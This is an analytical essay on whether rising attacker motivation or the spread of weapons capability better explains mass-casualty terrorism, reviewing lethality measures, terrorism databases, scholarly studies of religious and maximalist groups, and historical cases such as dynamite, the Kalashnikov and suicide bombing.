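# Attacker motivation and the spread of capability as causes of mass-casualty attacks

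## What can make attacks deadlier, and how deadliness is measured

A mass-casualty attack is one that kills many people at once. The term has no agreed minimum number of deaths, so a count of such attacks is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used. If such attacks become more common or kill more people, two obvious explanations are that attackers want more deaths than before, or that more people have the means to cause them.

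Motivation, or intent, covers how many people want to kill, how many deaths they want and how much effort they will put in. Capability is the knowledge, skill, materials, money and organisation that a given kind of attack requires, and capability diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to people who lacked it. A third explanation, spread by example, does not fit neatly under either heading. It occurs when people adopt a method they could already have used, after seeing others use it.

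The value of restricting access to dangerous skills depends on whether motive or capability limits the number of deaths. If hardly anyone wants to kill on a large scale, and the few who do can already find a way, then giving a thousand more people a dangerous skill adds few deaths unless motives change. But if many people want to cause mass death and lack the means, each widening of access adds deaths even when nobody's motives change. Controls on materials, restrictions on publication and limits on what an AI system will explain are therefore much more useful in the second case.

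### Four factors, multiplied

A simple product makes the disagreement more exact. For a given population and period:

expected deaths = N × w × a × d

N is the number of people, w is the share of them who want to cause mass death, a is the share of those who are able to do so, and d is the number of deaths per successful attack. In this model, everyone who is both willing and able carries out one successful attack in the period. This assumption is crude but enough to show how the factors combine.

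In an invented population of ten million, one person in a million wants to cause mass death, one in ten of those people is able to, and each successful attack kills 50. Ten people are willing, one of them is able, and the expected toll is 50. If the willing share rises tenfold, 100 people are willing, ten of them are able, and the toll is 500. If the able share rises tenfold instead, all ten willing people can act, and the toll is also 500. If both shares rise tenfold, the toll is 5,000.

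Willingness and ability are both necessary for an attack, so if either is zero, their product is zero. Showing that an attack could not have happened without the weapon therefore doesn't settle which factor explains it, because the attack also required the wish to use the weapon. The explanations can be distinguished by which factor has varied over time or between places. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a change in deaths can be roughly divided between the two factors. If deaths rise eightfold while the willing share doubles and the able share quadruples, wider ability accounts for two thirds of the rise on a logarithmic scale and wider willingness for one third.

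The share of willing people who are able to attack cannot exceed 100%, so wider access can multiply deaths only until every willing person is able. In the invented population, a tenfold increase in that share reaches the limit, whereas the willing share, at one in a million, could grow up to a millionfold. If only one willing person in ten thousand were able, the able share could grow up to ten-thousandfold. The factors also overlap. People who badly want a capability will work to acquire it, and deaths per success depend on both the weapon and how many deaths the attacker wanted.

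The able share also combines capability, access and awareness, which are often confused with each other and with the wish to kill. A capability exists once anyone can carry out the act. A particular person has access if they can carry it out themselves, which includes having any tacit knowledge involved (practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing). They have awareness if it has occurred to them that the capability can be used to kill.

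Vehicle attacks on crowds show why awareness should be treated as a separate factor. Cars and lorries had existed for a century, and most adults in rich countries had access to one, well before the 2017 attack in Barcelona. Invention and wider access therefore cannot explain an increase in such attacks. The remaining explanations are awareness that vehicles can be used this way and the wish to carry out an attack. Widely reported attacks may increase both.

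An attacker can also have access to a deadlier weapon without wanting to kill many people. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a criminal group that released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. One of the group's businesses also gave it access to a considerably more dangerous chemical, which Binder does not record the group using. The opposite case is far more common in his data on people who pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These people want to kill many others and know that such weapons exist, but they generally lack significant chemical or biological skill or experience, and so do not have full access.

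### Measures of deadliness

"Deadlier" can refer to at least six quantities. Total deaths and the number of attacks are simple counts. Mean deaths per attack, the usual meaning of lethality, is total deaths divided by the number of attacks. The median is the death toll of the middle attack when attacks are ranked by deaths. The share of attacks that kill anyone doesn't reflect how many people died in each, and a count of attacks above a threshold death toll excludes every attack below it.

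These measures can easily conflict. In a hypothetical base year, there are ten attacks, of which five kill nobody and the others kill 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 people. The table compares that year with three variations. In the first, every attack happens twice. In the second, the worst attack kills 33 people instead of 13. In the third, the five attacks that killed nobody do not happen.

| Measure | Base year | Twice as many attacks | One attack much worse | No bloodless attacks |
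|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total deaths | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Mean deaths per attack | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Median deaths per attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of attacks that kill | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Attacks that kill ten or more | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the number of attacks doubles but the attacks are no deadlier, total deaths and the number of mass-casualty attacks also double, while deaths per attack stay the same. A headline about record deaths and one about unchanged lethality would then both be accurate.

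The mean reaches 4 in two different ways. When the worst attack becomes much deadlier, that single event doubles the mean for the whole year. This is a persistent problem with terrorism figures because they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total and make averages unstable. When the attacks that kill no one disappear, the mean doubles even though the number of deaths has not risen. A group that stops bombing empty buildings will raise the average this way, and a reader who saw only the average might conclude that terrorists had become more intent on killing.

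Half of the attacks in the database of the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) killed nobody, according to NCTC's *2009 Report on Terrorism* (2010). The median death toll is therefore at or near zero, and it hardly changes when the worst attacks become more frequent or deadlier. It describes the typical attack well enough, but it is a poor measure of mass-casualty attacks.

*Weltweiter Terrorismus fällt auf ein Jahrzehntestief* (2026), a German-language press release from the Institute for Economics & Peace, reports that deaths from terrorism fell 28 percent in 2025, to 5,582, and incidents fell 22 percent, to 2,944. Deaths per incident therefore fell only from about 2.1 to 1.9, and most of the drop in deaths came from fewer attacks. In *Evolution of Global Terrorism*, LaFree and Dugan (2018) found that in 2014 total attacks and fatal attacks were both at their highest levels since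 1970. Those counts don't show whether the average attack had become deadlier.

Worldwide averages can also hide opposite regional trends. Wigle (2010), in *Introducing the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (WITS)*, used the NCTC's incident database to compare deaths per attack from 2005 to 2009. The ratio rose in most of the world and fell in Iraq and Afghanistan by enough to pull the worldwide trend down. Wigle suspected that suicide bombing caused the rise elsewhere, but suicide attacks made up only three to four percent of the total, and excluding them left deaths per attack essentially unchanged. He acknowledged that the analysis was rough, with the last quarter of 2009 estimated from the first three.

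Wigle also reports two explanations offered at the time for the rising toll: attackers were using technology more, or experienced fighters were becoming more skilled. Both concern capability, but tracking deaths per attack over time cannot distinguish either from a growing wish to kill, because all three would raise that ratio.

### What counts as an attack, and who counts it

Every average also depends on what counts as one attack. Wigle points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 might count as one, two, three or four incidents, depending on the rules used. Nearly 3,000 people died that day, so a dataset can list one attack with that toll or four attacks averaging about 750 deaths each. A count of attacks above a death threshold would rise by one or by four.

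Inclusion rules have an even larger effect. Until 2004 the US government's annual report covered only attacks that were both "international" and "significant". An attack was significant if it caused a death, a serious injury or $10,000 in damage. In 2004 NCTC recorded 3,195 incidents that met the definition of terrorism, but only 651 met both conditions. Wigle gives the example of two Russian airliners that Chechen bombers destroyed in one coordinated operation. Only one qualified, because it had two Israelis on board. The bombing of a Philippine ferry, which killed more than 100 people, did not qualify because the attackers, the victims and the waters were all Filipino. Such a filter can also distort the average, because it removes many of the attacks that hurt nobody.

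Researchers compile their own records of terrorism, mainly from news reports and other public documents, because few countries keep systematic figures. Court records are also of limited use. LaFree explains in *Toward a Criminology of Terrorism* that courts convict most terrorists of ordinary crimes, so court records do not identify them as terrorists. The researchers' records leave out violence by states, which LaFree thinks has probably killed and injured far more people. Four databases matter most for studying deadliness.

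The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers domestic and international attacks by non-state actors since 1970. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, runs the database, which held more than 200,000 attacks at the time of its *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). START includes failed attempts only if the attackers were already "out the door", and counts four simultaneous truck bombs in different parts of a city as four attacks. It also warns that some changes in the data over time are due to changes in how the data were collected.

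ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events) covers only transnational incidents, those whose attackers, victims or location involve more than one country. According to Flemming, Mickolus and Sandler's *Research Projects Using Vinyard Products*, its main file runs from 1968 to 2024 and draws on news media, interviews and official chronologies. An edition whose main file ends in 2019 holds more than 13,000 cases, according to the University of Toronto Map & Data Library's *ITERATE, International terrorism*.

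The RAND Database of Worldwide Terrorism Incidents, compiled by the American research organisation RAND, holds over 40,000 incidents from 1968 to 2009. It covers only international attacks up to 1997, and both domestic and international attacks from 1998. RAND's *Database Scope* defines terrorism by the nature of the act and excludes ordinary crime, even when a terrorist organisation committed it.

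LaFree and Dugan note in *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database* that domestic incidents greatly outnumber international ones. Studies using ITERATE, which covers only international attacks, therefore describe a different population of attacks from studies using the GTD, which covers both. They may reach different answers on lethality even if neither is mistaken.

All of these sources also define their subject partly by motive. The GTD includes an attack only if it meets at least two of three tests: a political, economic, religious or social goal, an intention to coerce or send a message to a wider audience, and a setting outside legitimate warfare. It therefore excludes an attack by someone who kills 20 people out of private rage, with no such goal and no audience in mind. Because terrorism data leave out some motives for killing, they are limited as a way to compare the effects of motive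 and means, which is one reason to examine mass shootings separately.

START's database of CBRN incidents partly makes up for another gap by including plots as well as attacks. Binder counts 593 events by ideologically motivated non-state actors between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. He counts 546 known deaths, which he thinks is probably too low. He says 31.3 percent of attacks had known deaths, but his own count of 65 out of 284 is about 23 percent.

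The remaining 309 events ended before anyone attempted an attack. These cases are valuable because they provide some of the little direct evidence about people who wanted to attack but did not. The GTD does not record them. Binder finds 32 plots that the plotters themselves are known to have abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. This is substitution, in which an attacker switches to another weapon or target when the first becomes harder to use. Anyone who counted only chemical and biological attacks would mistake those 12 cases for a decline in motive, despite the plotters' continued intent to attack.

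## The case that attackers came to want more deaths

The motive explanation starts from the claim that terrorists in the 1970s could have killed many more people than they did, and chose not to. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, made the best-known version of this claim at a 1975 meeting in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times (2008) quotes him as saying "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." Some bombers of the period called ahead to warn potential victims, and suicide missions were rare, although a few attacks were vicious even then.

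Jenkins thought of terrorism as theatre. He told PBS that the victims' identities make no difference to terrorists, because they aim their violence at the people watching. By 1985 he was applying the same reasoning to the deadliest weapons, arguing that a nuclear explosion, or mass killing with chemical or biological weapons, would not serve the purposes of most terrorist groups (Los Angeles Times, 1985). He also thought people had greatly exaggerated the chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon, but the argument about purpose doesn't depend on that, because a group with no use for mass death would not use such a weapon even if it had one.

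Bruce Hoffman, another terrorism scholar who worked at RAND, argued in the 1990s that religious terrorists lacked this restraint. Klein (2016) explains in *Ideology Isn't Everything* that, for Hoffman and the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, religious militants are not trying to win over the population they attack, so its revulsion does them little harm. Other writers Klein discusses add that believers can easily treat people of another faith as enemies, and that some regard killing and self-sacrifice as purifying acts. Unlike someone who kills for publicity, someone who thinks the killing is itself worthwhile has no reason to stop once the attack has drawn attention.

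The political scientist David Rapoport divided modern terrorism into four waves, each with its own dominant cause: an anarchist wave from the 1880s, an anti-colonial wave from the 1920s, a New Left wave from the 1960s and a religious wave from 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The scheme dates the shift to religious motives but does not itself explain lethality, and Rapoport attributed some of the religious wave's deadliness to tactics, singling out suicide bombing as its deadliest innovation. Klein cites counts of 45 active religious terrorist groups before 1993 and at least 111 by 1998. If religious groups do want more deaths than other groups, this growth would increase the number of people willing to kill on a large scale.

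By the end of the 1990s, writers such as Walter Laqueur were describing a "new terrorism". Dawson (2024), in *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?*, identifies three changes they usually had in mind. Religious and often apocalyptic aims had replaced local political ones, loose transnational networks had replaced national hierarchies, and indiscriminate attacks, including suicide missions against poorly defended targets, had become more common. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, seemed to fit the description. Only the change of aims is purely about motive. A transnational network, for example, also has more places to find money, weapons and expertise.

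David Tucker and Isabelle Duyvesteyn were among the critics who saw more continuity than the label suggested. Secular groups had killed large numbers of people long before the 1990s. The Irgun, a Zionist underground organisation, killed 91 people at the King David Hotel in Jerusalem in 1946, and Italian neo-fascists killed 85 at Bologna railway station in 1980. Religious terrorism dates back at least to the Zealots and Sicarii of Roman Judaea. Dawson endorses a reply by Ersun Kurtulus, who argued that the critics should have asked how often each trait occurred in each period, not whether it had ever occurred before. This is a fair objection to relying on examples of old massacres, but it applies equally to relying on recent ones. Kurtulus also complained that neither side had clearly defined the supposed new features.

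### Why an audience might limit killing

Klein gives the fullest account of why terrorist groups would limit the deaths they cause. Every group has to replace the members it loses, and it recruits mostly from its home population. A bomb that kills many people there kills potential supporters and pushes the undecided towards the government. Governments face the same problem when they retaliate indiscriminately against a rebellion, because people who can no longer stay safe by staying neutral may join the rebels. A terrorist attack abroad avoids this problem because potential recruits at home see the message without being among the victims.

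To use invented figures, suppose a group has weapons that could kill 200 people. An attack that kills k people gains it 10√k units of attention and loses it c × k units of support, where c measures how much its supporters mind each death. The group does best when one more death would lose it as much support as it gains in attention, which is at k = 25/c². If c is 1, the group prefers to kill 25 people. If c is 0.5, it prefers to kill 100. If c is zero, because the group has no supporters to lose or thinks that only God's approval counts, it kills all 200.

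A deadlier weapon makes no difference to the group that stops at 25 deaths, which already kills fewer people than it could. For the group with no restraint, a weapon that could kill 400 adds 200 deaths. On this account, a loss of restraint raises the death toll directly and also makes capability matter more.

How many deaths a group wants depends on the audience it cares about, and religion matters only if it changes that audience. Piazza and LaFree (2019), in *Islamist Terrorism, Diaspora Links and Casualty Rates*, analysed between 77,000 and 82,000 attacks from 1970 to 2016. Islamist groups with links to kin communities abroad caused fewer casualties per attack, which Piazza and LaFree attribute to the restraint those communities impose on groups they support. Islamist attacks also caused fewer casualties than attacks by other religious groups. Both results fit an explanation based on audiences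 better than one based on the doctrines of a particular faith.

Supporters may also reward killing. Conrad and Greene argue that extreme violence can help a group recruit in the short term, even if it damages the group's longer-term goals, and they found that attacks were more severe on average where domestic political competition was greater. In *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer found that among groups active between 1998 and 2007, those with more rivals were more lethal. Klein, by contrast, found that casualties per attack were about 2 percent lower for each additional group competing for the same audience. Because supporters may reward killing, c in the invented example could be negative for some groups, at least for a while. Whether a constituency restrains a group depends on what the constituency will tolerate and which other groups are competing for its support.

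### Comparing groups with different aims

If motive matters, groups with different aims should kill at different rates even after researchers allow for differences in strength. *The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) was one of the first systematic comparisons. It used records of terrorist organisations from 1998 to 2005 and negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are mostly small but include a few very large values. An organisation's ideology, size, control of territory and connections to other groups predicted how lethal it was, while state sponsorship, its age and the characteristics of its host country did not.

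This result is evidence for the importance of religious ideology, as Dawson argues. But the other three predictors are closer to capability. Members, allies and territory give a group labour, training and somewhere safe to prepare. Asal and colleagues argue that allied groups share intelligence, weapons and bomb-making expertise. Researchers who study the killing of civilians in civil wars have often given ideology even less weight. According to Ahmadov and Hughes (2017), in *Ideology and civilian victimization in civil war*, those who base their explanations on resources, organisation and territory either play down the role of ideology or reject it outright.

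In 2009, James Piazza divided Islamist groups into two types. "Strategic" groups such as Hamas pursue limited goals, like liberating a particular territory, while "universal/abstract" groups affiliated with al-Qaeda have much more ambitious aims that are harder for any government to satisfy. Only the second type caused significantly more casualties than other terrorist groups. Dawson reports that in Iraq, al-Qaeda affiliates carried out a third of Islamist attacks but caused 95.9 percent of the casualties from Islamist terrorism.

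Piazza also found that those affiliates caused four times as many casualties per attack as groups outside al-Qaeda. If the comparison were only with other Islamist groups, the shares just given would imply a ratio of about 47, so the fourfold figure presumably uses a wider comparison group. Either ratio is large, but it is less clear how far the difference reflects motive, because sorting groups by their aims, as Piazza does, is almost the same as sorting them by their connections. In his data, 14 percent of attacks came from groups with universal aims and 14 percent from groups with organisational or financial links to al-Qaeda. Such links can give a group money and skill as well as an ideology.

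Klein reanalysed the same 4,694 attacks, which caused an average of 9.7 casualties each, and argued that Piazza should have emphasised the difference between domestic and transnational attacks. Before he accounted for ideology, his model predicted about 15 casualties for a transnational attack and 8 for a domestic one. When he included ideology and goals, transnational attacks still caused more casualties, but a universal goal had no statistically significant effect. Adding measures of group size and state sponsorship did not change his conclusion about transnational attacks.

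Klein presents these results as a correction to accounts based on religion, but one of them supports Hoffman. Other groups killed more people abroad than at home, and Klein expected Islamist groups to do the same. Instead, his model predicted 22 casualties for a domestic Islamist attack and 19 for a transnational one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Islamist groups did not seem to share other groups' apparent restraint at home, as one would expect if they cared less about the local population's approval.

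Another reading is possible, because a domestic attack does not always hit the attackers' own constituency. When Sunni militants in Iraq bombed a Shia district, the attack was domestic, but few of their potential recruits lived there. Distinguishing the two readings would require data on who the victims were as well as which country they were in.

### Aims, tactics and deaths

*Do the Means Match the Ends?* (Talibova and Wayne, 2017) tested the link between aims and tactics on a larger scale. Talibova and Wayne compiled 69,540 attacks by 600 organisations between 1970 and 2015. They classified each organisation's goals as limited, such as policy changes and regional autonomy, or maximalist, which ranged from secession and regime change to social revolution and the creation of an empire.

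They reasoned that a government might grant a limited demand to stop the attacks, so groups with such demands should try to wear the public down with frequent, simple violence. No government will agree to its own overthrow, so "maximalist" groups, which seek this, should instead try to provoke a harsh response that drives people to their side. Spectacular attacks on the state are a good way to provoke one. The results partly supported this reasoning. Compared with groups that had limited demands, the odds that an attack would hit a government target were 33 percent higher for maximalist groups, and the odds that it would involve explosives, incendiaries or another "sensational" weapon were 27 percent higher. But the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they attacked.

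Attacks by maximalist groups also killed or wounded 1.2 more people on average, after Talibova and Wayne controlled for ideology, group size and other factors. The overall average was 6.4. They suggest that the choice of weapon explains the difference, but their model of casualties does not include weapon type, so it cannot test this. If they are right, motive and weapons are part of the same causal chain, in which a group's aims shape its choice of weapon and the weapon determines the number of casualties.

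Religion and size were associated with larger differences. Religious groups caused 4.4 more casualties per attack than right-wing groups, and groups with tens of thousands of members caused 4.8 more than groups with tens of members. All the variables together explained 0.7 percent of the variation in casualties between attacks. Heavy-tailed data make a low figure likely, and average differences between groups can still be real. But knowing what a group wants helps very little in predicting the number of casualties in its next attack.

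The maximalist category also covers far more than the religious groups that Hoffman and Laqueur had in mind. Nearly half of the attacks in the dataset came from groups seeking regime change, and most of those groups were left-wing. Piazza, by contrast, counted the overthrow of a particular government as a strategic goal. Both studies link ambitious aims to higher casualties, but they define ambitious aims differently.

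Dawson's review includes several studies that compare religious groups with others more directly. In GTD data from 1970 to 2017, Ido Levy found jihadist groups 41 to 77 percent more lethal than other groups, after controlling for their age, networks, sponsors, transnational attacks and use of suicide bombing. His results were similar with and without the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jennifer Carson and Matthew Suppenbach found that the odds of an attack killing anyone were more than three times higher if it was linked to the global jihadist movement. One very large attack cannot distort that measure. Brittnee Carter and colleagues found higher casualty rates for both Islamist and Christian groups, and the increase was larger for the Christian groups, so the pattern is not confined to one religion.

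In another study, Carter examined more than 2,500 attacks by nearly 140 groups and found that religious motivation multiplied the odds of an attack on civilians by 4.3. State sponsorship had no clear effect by itself, but religious groups with a sponsor attacked civilians at much higher rates than those without one. This is the pattern to expect if willingness and ability multiply each other's effects, although Carter measured the choice of target and not the number of deaths.

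### Suicide attacks and political goals

Suicide attacks complicate all of these comparisons. They kill more people than most other attacks, and in Levy's sample almost 70 percent of the groups that use them are jihadist. A religious group might therefore have a high death toll because of its tactics, whatever its members believe about killing.

Robert Pape went further, arguing in 2003 that suicide campaigns follow a strategic logic. Groups use them to force democracies to withdraw from territory that the attackers regard as their homeland. The Tamil Tigers, a secular separatist group in Sri Lanka, used suicide attacks extensively. As Asal and colleagues describe Pape's reasoning, voters in a democracy are likely to demand that the government do anything it can to stop the violence, and the resulting concessions encourage more and deadlier attacks. If Pape is right, a group that causes many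 deaths may want them only as a means of applying pressure, and may still have political goals and care how an audience responds.

Peter Henne's study, which Dawson also reviews, is the most direct reply. Henne looked only at suicide attacks, from 1980 to 2006, so every group he compared used the same tactic. Religious groups still caused more deaths than nationalist or leftist ones, even after he controlled for military occupation, political freedom and economic development. Suicide bombing therefore cannot fully explain the higher toll. Henne's finding does not refute Pape's account of why groups adopt the tactic, however, and it leaves open whether religious groups chose more crowded targets or had better bombs. Henne also disagreed with Piazza, since the type of religious group made little difference in his data.

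### The risk of circular reasoning

A death toll is poor evidence of how many deaths an attacker wanted. Bombs fail, buildings collapse unexpectedly and warnings don't reach people. The Irgun maintained that it had telephoned a warning before the King David Hotel explosion. If so, the 91 deaths were more than it intended. Conversely, a group that wanted to kill thousands but killed two would wrongly seem restrained if judged by its death toll.

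The argument becomes circular when researchers infer a wish for mass death from high casualties and then use that wish to explain the casualties. Dawson comes close to this when he argues that greater lethality is a reason to take religious motives seriously. His position is more careful, because he starts with what groups say about their motives and treats their behaviour as supporting evidence. Even so, researchers cannot tell from a group's stated religion how many deaths it wants. Finkel, Nielsen and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how to infer religious motives from what people do.

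Better evidence comes from what attackers say before an attack and from whom they choose to attack. Kurtulus points out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State openly declared that they intended to kill civilians and went to some length to justify it. Asal (2015) studied organisations that claim to represent ethnic minorities and found that attacks on civilians differ from violence in general, particularly in the role of ideology. A group may exaggerate its ambitions in public statements to frighten its enemies or impress recruits, but researchers can at least record those statements without knowing the death toll.

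### Deadliness with unchanged weapons

If changing motives made terrorism deadlier, deaths per attack should vary with ideology even where weapons stay the same. Groups with similar explosives, size and allies should kill at different rates if they answer to different audiences. A group that breaks with its supporters should become deadlier before it gains any new capability. A well-armed group that risks losing supporters should kill fewer people than it could.

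An appeal by Islamic State comes close to a natural test of the effect of motivation. In September 2014 its senior official Muhammad al-Adnani urged sympathisers in Western countries to kill disbelievers in any way they could, without waiting for approval. Dawson reports that attacks by sympathisers with no formal link to the group peaked over the following years. Many used vehicles and other ordinary means, so new weapons cannot explain the increase. But later messages also gave specific instructions on how to kill, so awareness of methods may have spread along with the wish to attack.

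The prediction would fail if a secular group with a large following acquired the weapons, training and allies of its deadliest religious counterparts and its attacks soon became just as lethal. Its earlier low death tolls would then have been due to a lack of means, not restraint.

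## The case that the means of killing spread

According to the capability explanation, some people have always wanted to kill for a cause, and deaths rise when a suitable weapon comes within their reach. *Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020) gives the fullest historical version of this argument. Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, thought her colleagues had concentrated on ideologies, leaders and organisations and neglected the tools attackers used.

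Cronin argues that attackers rarely invent anything and instead take a technology already in wide use and turn it to a purpose its makers did not foresee, so it matters who can get hold of it. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply by Cronin, explains her distinction between "closed" and "open" technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, states or scientific elites control access, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons. In an open one, the public can buy the technology, pass it on and find new uses for it. Cronin expects new patterns of violence to follow open revolutions.

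Most open technologies never become important weapons. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) describes Cronin's view that attackers look for tools that are accessible, cheap, simple, effective and easy to carry and conceal. It also helps if a tool works in many settings, combines well with other new technologies, has symbolic power and can be used in unexpected ways. Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, objects that almost all of these traits also make a technology useful for good purposes. Cars had most of them long before vehicle attacks on crowds became common, so the list is more useful for ruling out technologies as weapons than for predicting which one attackers will adopt next.

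### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as an explosive for mining and engineering. Armies had little use for it because it was too shattering and unstable for long-range artillery, so revolutionaries pioneered its use in small bombs. Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories abroad, but competitors copied it, and Cronin counts as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict something that railways and mines relied on.

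In 1881 the Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") used dynamite to kill Tsar Alexander II. Irish republicans also used it, and anarchists carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded more than 300. Hammes describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew more people to anarchism, which led to more bombings and better tactics. If he is right, dynamite increased both the number of willing attackers and the share of them who were able to attack.

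Cronin's most striking evidence is that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the claim that supply limited the violence, but it is a weak test. A 150-mile radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than all of England, and manufacturers had good reason to build near the mines, railways and cities where labour conflict was also common. If 85 percent of the population lived that close to a factory, about 85 percent of bombings would happen there even if the factories made no difference.

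The order of events is better evidence for Cronin. The Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane proposed "propaganda of the deed", the idea that violent acts spread a political message better than words, in 1857. The theory behind the motive therefore predated dynamite by ten years, and the wave of bombings came only after dynamite was invented. But 14 years also passed between Nobel's patent and the tsar's death, so access did not start the wave by itself. Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer, notes that Cronin doesn't explain why particular ideologies took hold when they did. The historian Randall Law, who introduced the roundtable, considers the campaign by the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, and lynching required no new weapon.

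It is harder to tell whether places with dynamite but no grievance avoided bombings, because a list of bombings omits the mining towns where people handled dynamite daily and nobody used it to attack anyone. Hammes reports 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. That count probably omits many bombings with other motives, since by 1908 the New York Times was reporting one bombing a month in Chicago alone. Still, far more Americans must have had access to dynamite than ever used it to attack people. Hammes credits regulation with reducing the bombings in Europe and says that those in the United States continued until the country dealt with their social causes. On his account, removing either the means or the motive could reduce the violence.

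### The Kalashnikov

The AK-47 rifle began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948, and Stalin kept it so secret that the Soviet Union did not even supply it to North Korea during the Korean War. It reached the outside world during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when newspapers worldwide printed a photograph of an insurgent carrying one. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used the rifle to win allies and as a kind of export currency. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were producing it, and Yugoslavia copied it without Soviet help. It was light, simple and very reliable, and Hammes thinks it gave small groups at least as much firepower as government forces in close fighting.

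Cronin compares how often rebels defeated states before and after the Kalashnikov spread. They won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent of the time after 1950, according to the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on wars. Law and colleagues report that she regards the rifle as an important and neglected reason for the change, but not the only one. The dates don't fit very well, because the second period begins about six years before the rifle appeared outside Soviet hands. That period also coincides with the collapse of the European empires and with superpower support for rebels. In addition, the comparison measures rebel victories, not the number of people killed per attack.

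She also cites an estimate, published in 2006, that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year. Even if this is accurate, fewer people than that would have been saved if the rifle had not existed, because many of the killers would have found another gun. The number saved depends on how many killers would not have found one, and on how much less deadly the substitutes would have been.

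In Hungary, insurgents got hold of Kalashnikovs after the uprising had begun. Poland and East Germany both made the rifles, but their governments kept them from the public. The absence of civil war in those two countries therefore doesn't show what open access does where people have no reason to fight.

Avant asked why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin replied that she wanted to know how these two weapons had such an outsized effect when better technologies did not, and that she also examined explosives that failed to catch on, including guncotton and gelignite. Her choice makes sense for a study of how weapons spread, but it is less suited to estimating how often cheap, simple and open technologies lead to violence, because that estimate would also have to count the many technologies that did not.

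### Which groups adopted suicide bombing

*Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that the main obstacle to suicide bombing is organisational. The equipment costs about $150, by an estimate Horowitz cites, but a group must also be able to change how it recruits and trains people, persuade some of them to accept certain death, and cope with losing them. He therefore expected the tactic to spread to groups that could make these changes and had links to others already using it.

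Hezbollah, a Shia militant group in Lebanon, carried out its first suicide attack in November 1982. Its bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut the following year made the tactic famous. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where they apparently trained with Hezbollah. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998. Horowitz concludes from this that the tactic involves tacit knowledge, and that wanting to use it is sometimes not enough.

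He calls this kind of contact direct diffusion. In indirect diffusion, a group copies something it has only heard or read about, as Hamas did after reports of the Tamil Tigers' methods. Direct diffusion transfers a capability in the ordinary sense, while indirect diffusion is often closer to spread by example, because the group may already have had everything but the idea.

To test his theory, Horowitz started with 823 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether each group ever used a suicide attack. Religious groups and groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were significantly more likely to do so, while nationalist aims made no significant difference. Age mattered mainly among religious groups. Those up to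 five years old had an estimated 50 to 60 percent probability of adopting suicide attacks, compared with 27 percent for those aged 15 years and 15 percent for those aged 22. For non-religious groups up to five years old, the estimated probability never exceeded 7.5 percent.

Horowitz compares older groups to established companies that struggle with disruptive products. The groups' commanders have built careers on existing methods and can block new ones. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) cites three of the most successful groups of the earlier period: the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque separatists of ETA. Of these, only the PLO's main faction, Fatah, adopted suicide bombing, almost two decades after the tactic appeared.

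Horowitz's measure of age makes his statistical result less convincing. He counted the years from a group's founding to 2006, regardless of when the group adopted the tactic or ceased to exist. A group that formed in 1970 and dissolved in 1975 would count as 36 years old, although it never had the chance to copy Hezbollah. About two thirds of the adopters he lists first used suicide attacks in 2002 or later, so adopters may appear young partly because they were founded when the tactic was popular. Horowitz replied to this objection that the early adopters were usually young as well.

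In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case after addressing problems in his research design and found that it did not support his theory. They think the need to overcome a technologically superior enemy better explains who adopted the tactic. In a later exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they argued that a group's size measures its flexibility better than its age does.

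Motive could also explain some of the evidence. The Provisional IRA judged its operations partly by whether its members survived and whether civilian casualties stayed low, so it may not have wanted to use suicide bombing. Horowitz replies that the Tamil Tigers mostly aimed their suicide attacks at well-defended targets, and that the IRA could have done the same. This answers the concern about civilians but not the one about members' lives. The evidence on religion is just as ambiguous. Horowitz treats religion as a network through which knowledge spreads, but Hoffman would expect the same pattern if religious groups were more willing to kill and die. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers another explanation, that collectivist cultures make attackers easier to recruit.

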